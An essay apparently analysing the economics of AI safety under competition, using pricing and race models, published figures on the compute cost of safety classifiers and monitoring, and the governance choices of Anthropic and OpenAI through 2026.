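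A delay does more harm when a model's tenure is short. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for about 18 weeks. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in August 2026. If the pause delayed their release by two weeks, they would lose about 11% of a tenure as short as GPT-5's, but only about 4% of a one-year tenure.

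The condition probably overstates the cost of delay. The developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits, so it loses only the extra profit from the new one. A delay also holds back any competitor that relies on distilling the leader's model, whereas the condition assumes that competitors will overtake the new model on a fixed date.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages can lead firms to deploy a risky AI system too early, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait, letting its rivals take the risk of deploying first so that it can learn from their experience.

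A cap on training has a lasting effect on the lead. In the earlier example, imitation erodes 10% of the lead between releases and each 350 of research adds 1 to it. A leader that starts 10 ahead and spends all its profit on research, 700 at first and more as its lead grows, is 25.9 ahead after ten releases. If a cap holds its research spending to 175 per release, the lead shrinks to 6.7 over the same ten releases and eventually approaches 5. The leader remains profitable, since a lead of 5 earns it 350 per release and it spends only half of that. But if investors also give the rival 350 for each release, the capped leader falls behind at the eleventh, while an uncapped leader would keep its lead of 10.

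### Choosing safety in a race

A leader that cared only about its profit from sales would choose a safety cost of zero, since each increase of 1 lowers that profit by 70. But a serious accident would harm the developer too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers that take this harm into account.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams.

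If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team chooses

safety level = capability gap to the second team ÷ enmity

or complete safety if that is more than 1. The reasoning is much like limit pricing, with teams undercutting each other on safety instead of price. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety level is 0.6. To win, the second team would have to choose a safety level below 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of at most 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of a payoff of 0.5, which is also worth 0.3. It therefore gains nothing by undercutting. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would undercut it and win. The leader stops at 0.6, leaving a 40% chance of disaster.

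In both models, a leader can maintain more safety if its lead is larger. With no training cost to repay, the leader in the pricing model can accept a safety cost as large as its cost lead. In the race model with an enmity of 1, the safety level equals the capability gap. That gap tends to narrow with more competitors, averaging a third of the range of capabilities with two teams and a sixth with five.

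Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and 67% if they know both capabilities. AI developers are probably closer to the second case because they can try one another's released models, although they know less about models still in development.

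The race model cannot show whether a careful developer would survive as a business, because it has no prices or customers and the losing developers have nothing to sell.

### Computing prices and the safety tax

AI safety researchers call the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one the "safety tax". Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how it interacts with the price of computing. Each developer in their model buys computing and divides it between performance and safety:

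performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β determine how quickly extra computing helps, and θ (theta) is the safety tax. If θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and its safety is its chance of not causing a disaster. A disaster harms every developer. The equations have no simple solution, so Jensen and colleagues solved them numerically for many combinations of values.

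For identical developers, cheaper computing reduces safety if θ is greater than α ÷ β. Suppose α and β are both ½ and a developer doubles its computing for both purposes. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29%, because the more capable system is so much harder to make safe. If θ is ½, the odds rise by 19%.

Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount on computing for one developer can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small. The other developers can barely compete, so the favoured one can spend heavily on safety and still win. This agrees with the pricing model, in which a lower marginal cost gives the leader more room for a safety cost. However, any reduction in the leader's cost helps in the pricing model, whereas Jensen and colleagues find that a moderate discount can make matters worse. Safety often declines even if the discount goes to a developer that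 takes safety somewhat more seriously than the others. One reason is that a rival that falls further behind may cut corners on safety to keep up. The pricing model leaves this out because it treats the rival's safety cost as given.

In the laboratory study *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Participants' choices also depended on what their opponent had done before. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical model of competition between states, instead finds that a follower with low capability will avoid a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. The experimental result may not carry over to companies, because players in an experiment risk very little by gambling.

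Jensen and colleagues assume that no developer enters or leaves the market, so their model describes how a developer behaves while competing, but not whether it can afford to continue.

### Race models from 2026

In a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low. At intermediate levels of risk, they may either race or adopt a form of mutual restraint. At high levels, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not.

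When the firms show restraint, the firm that is behind still races. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety knowledge covers, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Its lead lets it wait, as a developer does when it delays a release. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can get further ahead before its rival responds.

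*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry shifts towards speed.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster developers would go if they competed than if they followed a common rule. In the model, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the rule that is best for the three of them together, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of competition to match that speed, so these figures are not forecasts.

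The model is more useful for showing how developers respond to a rule. If every developer has to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if developers did not respond by putting all their remaining computing into capability research. Leaving none for customers does not hurt them in the model, which ignores revenue from sales. In a market where sales pay for training, they could not go that far. Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partly.

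### Safety work that raises quality

The calculations so far assume that safety is a burden, but some safety work makes a product better, and s can then be negative. Jensen and colleagues allow for this with a zero or negative θ. They give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were very safe as well as capable.

Suppose better testing adds 2 to the leader's cost per unit but makes its model reliable enough that buyers would pay 5 more. The net safety cost is −3, and the leader's profit rises from 700 to 910. If the rival makes the same improvement, the leader's profit falls back to 730 and most of the benefit goes to buyers.

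This objection holds for a good deal of safety work, but it doesn't remove the problem. A developer interested only in profit would also adopt every measure with a negative safety cost, meaning one that earns more than it costs. Only measures beyond those put a safety-constrained developer at a disadvantage. Its safety work could therefore raise its profits overall even if the last few measures cost more than they earn.

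The cost of the same safety measure can also be negative for one customer and positive for another. For example, a hospital may pay extra for a cautious model that a security team finds frustrating.

### What safety measures cost to run

Developers have published a few figures for the extra computing that safety measures use. The table converts each into a safety cost for the leader in the running example, whose marginal cost is 20. The conversion is illustrative and assumes each measure covers everything the developer sells.

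| Measure | Extra computing | Safety cost | Leader's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers | 23.7% | 4.7 | 368 |
| OpenAI's safety reasoning, 2025 peak | about 19% | 3.8 | 433 |
| OpenAI's new monitoring, August 2026 | about 20% | 4.0 | 420 |
| Anthropic's later classifiers | about 1% | 0.2 | 686 |

Classifiers are programs that check requests and answers for misuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how the company reduced their cost. The later system first runs a very cheap check that reuses calculations the model has already made, then sends only suspicious conversations to a more expensive classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper that describes the system, reports that this costs a fortieth as much as running that kind of classifier on everything.

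The new system also refuses fewer harmless requests. The first version refused an additional 0.38% of them, and the later one refused 0.05% during a month of use. The safety constraint therefore now requires less extra computing and makes the product less useful by a smaller amount.

In October 2026, Anthropic described an even simpler method in which the model assesses each conversation right after it responds. The developer has already stored the model's processing of the conversation, so the method needs only a short instruction and a few tokens of output, according to *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). If an assessment took 50 tokens and the average answer 1,000, it would add about 5% to the output. The method wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, or 10,000 in every million, and staff time spent checking these would add to the cost.

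OpenAI's figures are higher but cover different things. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) states that safety reasoning, in which a model checks content against written policies, took up to 16% of total computing in some launches, which adds 19% to the computing used for everything else. OpenAI often starts with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts them as it learns about the risks, so 16% is a peak. The 20% for its new monitoring applies only to the riskiest work. Constantin reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for this monitoring, as the pricing model predicts for a cost that competitors do not share.

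A developer with high margins may be able to afford even a 20% overhead. If Anthropic spends about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue, 20% more computing would cost it 3 cents and 1% more would cost it 0.15 cents. Its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 15 cents per dollar, so the 20% overhead would take a fifth of that. The 15 cents for serving is uncertain. Developers also have more reason to publish a cost they have reduced than one they have not.

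Published figures for fixed safety costs are scarcer. OpenAI said it "incurred great cost" in strengthening its safeguards after a security incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but it gave no amount. Outside experts estimated that the computing used to investigate the incident cost $4 million to $15 million, at most 0.3% of what OpenAI spent on research in the four months before GPT-5.

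When computing is scarce, the overhead of safety measures costs more than you would expect from these percentages. If the leader in the running example has just enough chips to supply 70 units, a 20% overhead cuts that to 58. The leader can then no longer serve everyone who would buy at the limit price, and the rival can be sure of a profit of about 34 from the customers left over.

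## How a constrained developer could stay in the market

If a developer's lead is too small to cover the cost of its safety measures, it needs customers or investors who will pay for them, or competitors that accept similar costs. Otherwise it has to relax the measures or shrink. Companies often do some of both, so whether one has survived depends on how much of its safety measures and size it has to keep to count as surviving.

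### Four senses of survival

A developer stays solvent if it can pay its bills, from sales or investors' money. It keeps its customers if it still makes a substantial share of sales. It stays at the frontier if it keeps training models about as capable as the best. It keeps its constraint if it still follows the safety rules it set itself, even when they become expensive.

A developer can succeed by one measure and fail by another. A research laboratory with rich backers, for example, can be solvent with hardly any customers. In the running example, the leader with a safety cost of 7 kept every customer but had no reason to train another model.

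Competition puts pressure on a developer to drop its safety constraint, because that is often the cheapest way to stay solvent, keep its customers and pay for its next model. Suppose the leader spent 350 on training and bears a safety cost of 5, so it just breaks even. If the rival's cost then falls from 30 to 27, the leader earns 146 with its safety measures and 511 without them. Only the second amount covers its training cost. Dropping the measures would let it meet all three goals, and its accounts would look like those of a company that had survived, even though it had given up the constraint.

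A developer can spend less on safety without weakening its constraint. Anthropic cut the extra computing for its misuse classifiers from 24% to about 1% by finding a more efficient way to run them. Stronger evidence of weakening would be a developer changing its rules just as they are about to hurt its business.

### Buyers who pay for safety

If every buyer in the running example would pay 5 more for a safer model, a safety cost of 5 would leave the leader's profit at 700. More likely, only some buyers would pay more for safety. Suppose two developers can each serve a model at a cost of 20, and one adds safety measures that cost 10. Suppose also that a fifth of buyers would pay 15 more for the safer model, and the rest would pay nothing extra.

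If the developers can charge the two groups different prices, the careful developer sells to the first group at 35, its competitor's cost plus the premium. It sells 16 units and earns 80. That may keep a small specialist in business, but the premium would have to be about 32 for the developer to repay a training cost of 350.

Buyers will pay most readily for safety measures that protect them. A bank gains from a model that doesn't leak its data, but it gains much less from paying for a safeguard that stops a stranger from making a biological weapon, because it gets the same protection if other customers pay. Most buyers also can't check how safe a model is, so a developer that only sounds careful might collect the same premium as one that is careful.

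There is little evidence that customers switch developers for such reasons. In February 2026 OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reports that some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude, but gives no numbers. A consumer protest over military use is also weak evidence of what a large company would pay for safety testing.

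Employees may matter more than customers to a constrained developer's survival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, safety measures can offset some of the disadvantage they create by attracting researchers, and competitors may copy them for the same reason.

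This also gives employees some power to enforce the constraint. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that staff might leave if they felt it was not living up to its values. But that power depends on what employees believe, and those who think Anthropic must stay ahead to do any good might accept weaker rules.

### Customers the leader cannot serve

A constrained developer with higher costs can also sell to customers the leader lacks the computing capacity to serve. In the running example, when the leader could supply only 40 units, the rival could be sure of a profit of 225. A safety cost of 10 would reduce that profit to 100, and only a safety cost of 30 would eliminate it.

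The constrained developer can serve the leader's leftover customers only if it has spare computing capacity of its own. In 2026 Anthropic was short of capacity, and one of its suppliers, SpaceX, is also a competitor. And the opportunity lasts only as long as the leader's chip shortage. Once the leader has enough chips to supply 70 units, the rival makes no profit even without a safety cost, so the leftover customers are a poor basis for planning a series of expensive training runs.

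### Investors, donors and governments

Investors can cover safety costs that customers are unwilling to pay. With a training cost of 350 and a safety cost of 7, the leader falls 140 short on each model. A backer willing to lose that much each time could keep it at the frontier. If the training cost doubled and nothing else changed, the backer would have to provide 490 per model.

Donors are unlikely to give a constrained developer enough money. OpenAI began as a non-profit, but a frontier developer now spends billions of dollars a year on research. Investors have supplied such sums. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. With those reserves, it could afford a costly safety measure for some time, but investors who expect a return may be less willing to pay for one indefinitely.

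Anthropic has tried to limit what investors can demand. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's prospectus. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, except the election of those directors. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot vote to remove a safety measure against the founders' wishes. They can still sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive for Anthropic.

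These arrangements protect the decision-makers' freedom to weaken the constraint as well as to keep it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and regards the trust as a sound governance body but not an AI safety body. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, wants investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Because Anthropic has grown rapidly, it has not yet faced a severe test of that kind.

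Amazon and Google were both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest sources of revenue, PitchBook (2026) noted in June, so losing the support of either would reduce both its sales and its access to capital. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 because of safety concerns. Staying private avoids quarterly scrutiny by the stock market, but OpenAI still needs investors' money.

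A government could be the most patient backer because it doesn't need a profit, but it may also want fewer restrictions on how it uses the model.

### Rules that bind every developer

When a safety rule applies to all developers, buyers pay for safety through higher prices. In the running example, with a training cost of 350, such a rule raised the safety cost the leader could afford from 5 to 35.

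Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators working inside each company with access similar to an employee's. It would also control the pace of progress at the frontier and limit how quickly AI can improve itself. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that he suggests developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. A regulator could extend the wait.

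Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, which is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. The pricing model predicts a gap like this, because a developer can sustain much more caution when its competitors have to match it. Amodei argues that even 14 days prevents the tightest form of self-improvement, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends.

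The advantage of a common rule shrinks quickly if some competitors are outside it. Suppose the rule binds the leader and the rival, but an outsider can supply the same product for 33 without safety measures. The leader can then charge at most 33. With a training cost of 350, the safety cost it can afford falls from 35 to 7.8. If the safety cost exceeds 13, it loses every customer to the outsider.

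A Chinese developer could be outside the reach of an American law. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and his plan includes coordination with China and continued controls on chip exports. A country can also apply its rules to every model sold there, including foreign ones. That protects careful developers' sales within its borders, but it doesn't slow a competitor that trains and sells elsewhere.

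Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that critics argue leading developers want rules partly to keep out smaller competitors. Their concern is reasonable under the pricing model, because a fixed compliance cost is hardest on the firm with the fewest sales. A law could reduce this problem by applying only above a certain level of computing or capability. The more immediate problem is that Congress has passed no such law as of early December 2026.

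### Agreements to slow down, assist or merge

Developers could also try to agree on limits themselves. OpenAI adopted a charter in 2018, when it feared a race that would leave too little time for safety. The charter promises that OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

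The promise lets OpenAI decide which projects share its values and how close they are to building AGI, and it leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI's April 2026 principles do not repeat the promise. Desmarais concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside, though the charter was still on its website in June. Under the new principles, OpenAI expects to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. A competitor could not safely count on OpenAI's help under either document.

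In the pricing model, assistance or a merger would let a careful leader spend much more on safety. Without a rival, the leader charges the monopoly price and can afford a safety cost of up to 42.6 when training costs 350. Buyers pay for most of the extra safety. The table compares this with other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Highest safety cost the leader can afford | Price at that cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
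| Leader bears the cost alone | 5 | 30 |
| A backer adds 140 per model | 7 | 30 |
| Common rule, with an outsider whose cost is 33 | 7.8 | 33 |
| Every buyer pays 5 more for safety | 10 | 35 |
| Common rule for all developers | 35 | 65 |
| Merger or assistance | 42.6 | 81.3 |

The last row also shows why antitrust law, which protects competition, poses a difficulty. A merged developer could choose a safety cost of zero, charge 60 and keep a profit of 1,600. Its promise to spend the money on safety would have to be enforced some other way.

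An agreement to slow down raises a similar problem, because customers lose improvements whether the motive is safety or profit. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's xAI endorsed the idea the same day, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

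Amodei wrote that some of the necessary conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not wait for one. OpenAI then confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They want an injunction and triple damages.

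The companies could answer that each decided independently to be more careful. Copying a competitor's safety measure is generally lawful if the companies have not agreed to do it. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. Using outside evaluators need not by itself limit how fast a company improves its products. A shared limit on the pace of progress is harder to defend. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' association justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that the ban protected public safety.

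Mills reports that a bill Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July would exempt developers that share information about threats. Such a narrow exemption would probably not cover an agreement on the pace of development. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without one. That seems plausible for sharing test results, but much less so for agreeing on when to train.

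Even an agreement of the easier kind can fail. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to stress-test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, sees this as a limit of voluntary agreements in general, but one failed contract is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

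### Promises that depend on a rival's safeguards

A developer can avoid bearing the cost of a safety constraint alone by making the constraint depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on severe risks, allows OpenAI to lower its requirements for a kind of dangerous capability if another developer releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards.

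OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous capability from one's own customers prevents little harm if the capability is already widely available.

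The last condition should prevent a downward spiral between two developers that both follow such a policy. If the first lowers its safeguards but keeps them above the second's, the second has no excuse to lower its own. But a third developer with almost no safeguards could allow both to lower theirs much further. OpenAI also judges the overall risk itself, when it has a commercial reason to find that the risk is small.

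Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. In the clause's defence, a developer that would drop a constraint it cannot afford anyway does better to announce in advance the conditions for doing so. The clause may still weaken the constraint if competitors infer from it that careless behaviour will lower the standard.

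### What Anthropic kept and what it gave up

Anthropic comes closest to testing these routes in practice. It presents itself as safety-focused, sells one of the strongest public models and had about 14 times as much revenue in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. It has therefore done well in the first three senses of survival, but its record on the fourth is mixed.

Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to halt training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and replaced it with more flexible, non-binding plans. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

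That argument may well be correct, but Anthropic could have foreseen this situation when it made the promise. A commitment to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, which is also when pausing would set the developer back most.

In the same month, Anthropic kept a different constraint under heavy pressure, refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon on 28 February. The legal dispute was unresolved when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October.

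The pricing model suggests why a company might keep a rule against selling to certain customers but drop a rule requiring it to pause. In the running example, turning away 5% of its buyers would cost the leader 35, while pausing for half of a model's tenure would cost it 350 and might let the rival overtake it. But a government can discourage other organisations from buying from a developer, so refusing to sell to it can cost the developer far more than the lost contract.

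In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have a legal reason to list every serious risk, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic would sacrifice to reduce those risks. Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

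In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That belief gives Anthropic a strong commercial reason to resist the limits Amodei recommends.

A month later, Anthropic did postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei announced the decision on 30 November, and no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is very substantial when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

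A six-week delay would take up a third of a model's tenure if that tenure were as short as GPT-5's. Anthropic probably loses less than that, because it can still sell its existing models and use the chips to serve customers or run experiments. The delay is still a better test of the constraint than a written promise, because Anthropic held back without any sign that its rivals would do the same.

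### Twenty days without its best models

The US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were off the market from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Anthropic did not choose this constraint, but the episode could show what happens when a developer suddenly cannot sell its best products.

In the basic model, all the leader's customers go to the rival and come back when the leader returns. Switching costs could keep them with the rival. If the rival sells at its cost of 30 and switching back costs buyers 10 per unit, the leader would have to charge no more than 20 to match the rival's offer. That is the leader's own cost, so it could not win those customers back at a profit.

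There seem to be no public figures on where Anthropic's customers went. Twenty days of its sales come to about $2.5 billion at the second quarter's average rate and $3.7 billion at the third quarter's. Only some of this came from the two models, and customers could also switch to Anthropic's older ones. Revenue still grew by nearly half from the second quarter to the third, so if customers did leave en masse, the company must have found many new ones.

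Growth slowed sharply from the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz blames weaker models, complaints about how Anthropic retains customers' data, and strong competition from OpenAI. The government soon restricted OpenAI's release of new models too, Parekh reports, which makes the effect of the withdrawal even harder to isolate. Daily usage by model before and after 12 June would show how many customers moved to a competitor and how many returned.

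### Did the constraint survive?

This history may show that a safety-focused developer can lead the market. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business and kept growing. Amodei says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, the real market contradicts the limit-pricing model's harshest prediction, that any safety cost drives out a developer without a large enough cost lead.

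One company's success shows that success is possible, but not how likely it was, because a careful developer that failed early would have attracted little attention. The record also can't show whether safety helped Anthropic or whether a strong coding product and talented staff made up for the disadvantages of safety. Demand grew rapidly throughout, so we don't yet know what Anthropic would do in a long slump.

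A second reading is that competition gradually weakened the constraint. The February decision is the strongest evidence for this, since Anthropic cited its rivals' behaviour as the reason. The State of AI reports that a researcher who joined Anthropic for its reputation and later resigned called its safety work sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. The six-week delay and the 14-day wait suggest that the constraint did not weaken steadily, but Anthropic took these measures voluntarily and can easily stop.

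A third reading is that Anthropic was never much constrained. On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark. Karpf (2026) had argued in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted others to slow.

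The known costs of Anthropic's everyday safeguards partly support the signers. The 1% of extra computing is a trivial burden, but enforcing the company's rules on customers may not be. Nolan reports that, by Anthropic's estimate, 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. That share of first-half revenue is $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion.

If serving those customers cost 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, refusing them from the start would have removed roughly 43% to 61% of Anthropic's adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion. The share is large because most of Anthropic's other costs would have stayed the same. The loss would have been smaller if Anthropic could have sold the computing to someone else. Full enforcement would therefore probably be a real sacrifice, though Anthropic also appears to have been earning this money before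 it discovered the violations.

The signers mainly object that a company could spend heavily on safeguards and still be reckless if it built a technology nobody could control. The dispute is partly about what the constraint should be. Anthropic accepts limits on how it develops and sells frontier AI, but its harshest critics think safety requires not racing to build self-improving AI at all.

Anthropic's survival could also speed up the race, even if its constraint is real. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have arrived more slowly without the two companies' rivalry. Murgia's *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) also traces a race-like dynamic to the split between them. Amodei accepts part of this argument, saying that a leading company has more influence on others' safety practices but also accelerates the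 field.

A more careful developer's entry into the market reduces the danger only if it lowers the other developers' combined risk by more than the newcomer adds. Suppose, for illustration, that two developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, for a total of about 4%, and a third enters with a 1% chance. If competition makes the first two hurry and raises their chances to 3% each, the total rises to about 7%. If they instead copy the newcomer's safety measures and their chances fall to 1% each, the total falls to about 3%.

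Amodei believes Anthropic has passed this test by spreading safety methods and responsible practices. But OpenAI, Google and others might have competed almost as hard without Anthropic, or might have moved more slowly and shared less safety research. Anthropic's sales and market share cannot show which is more likely.
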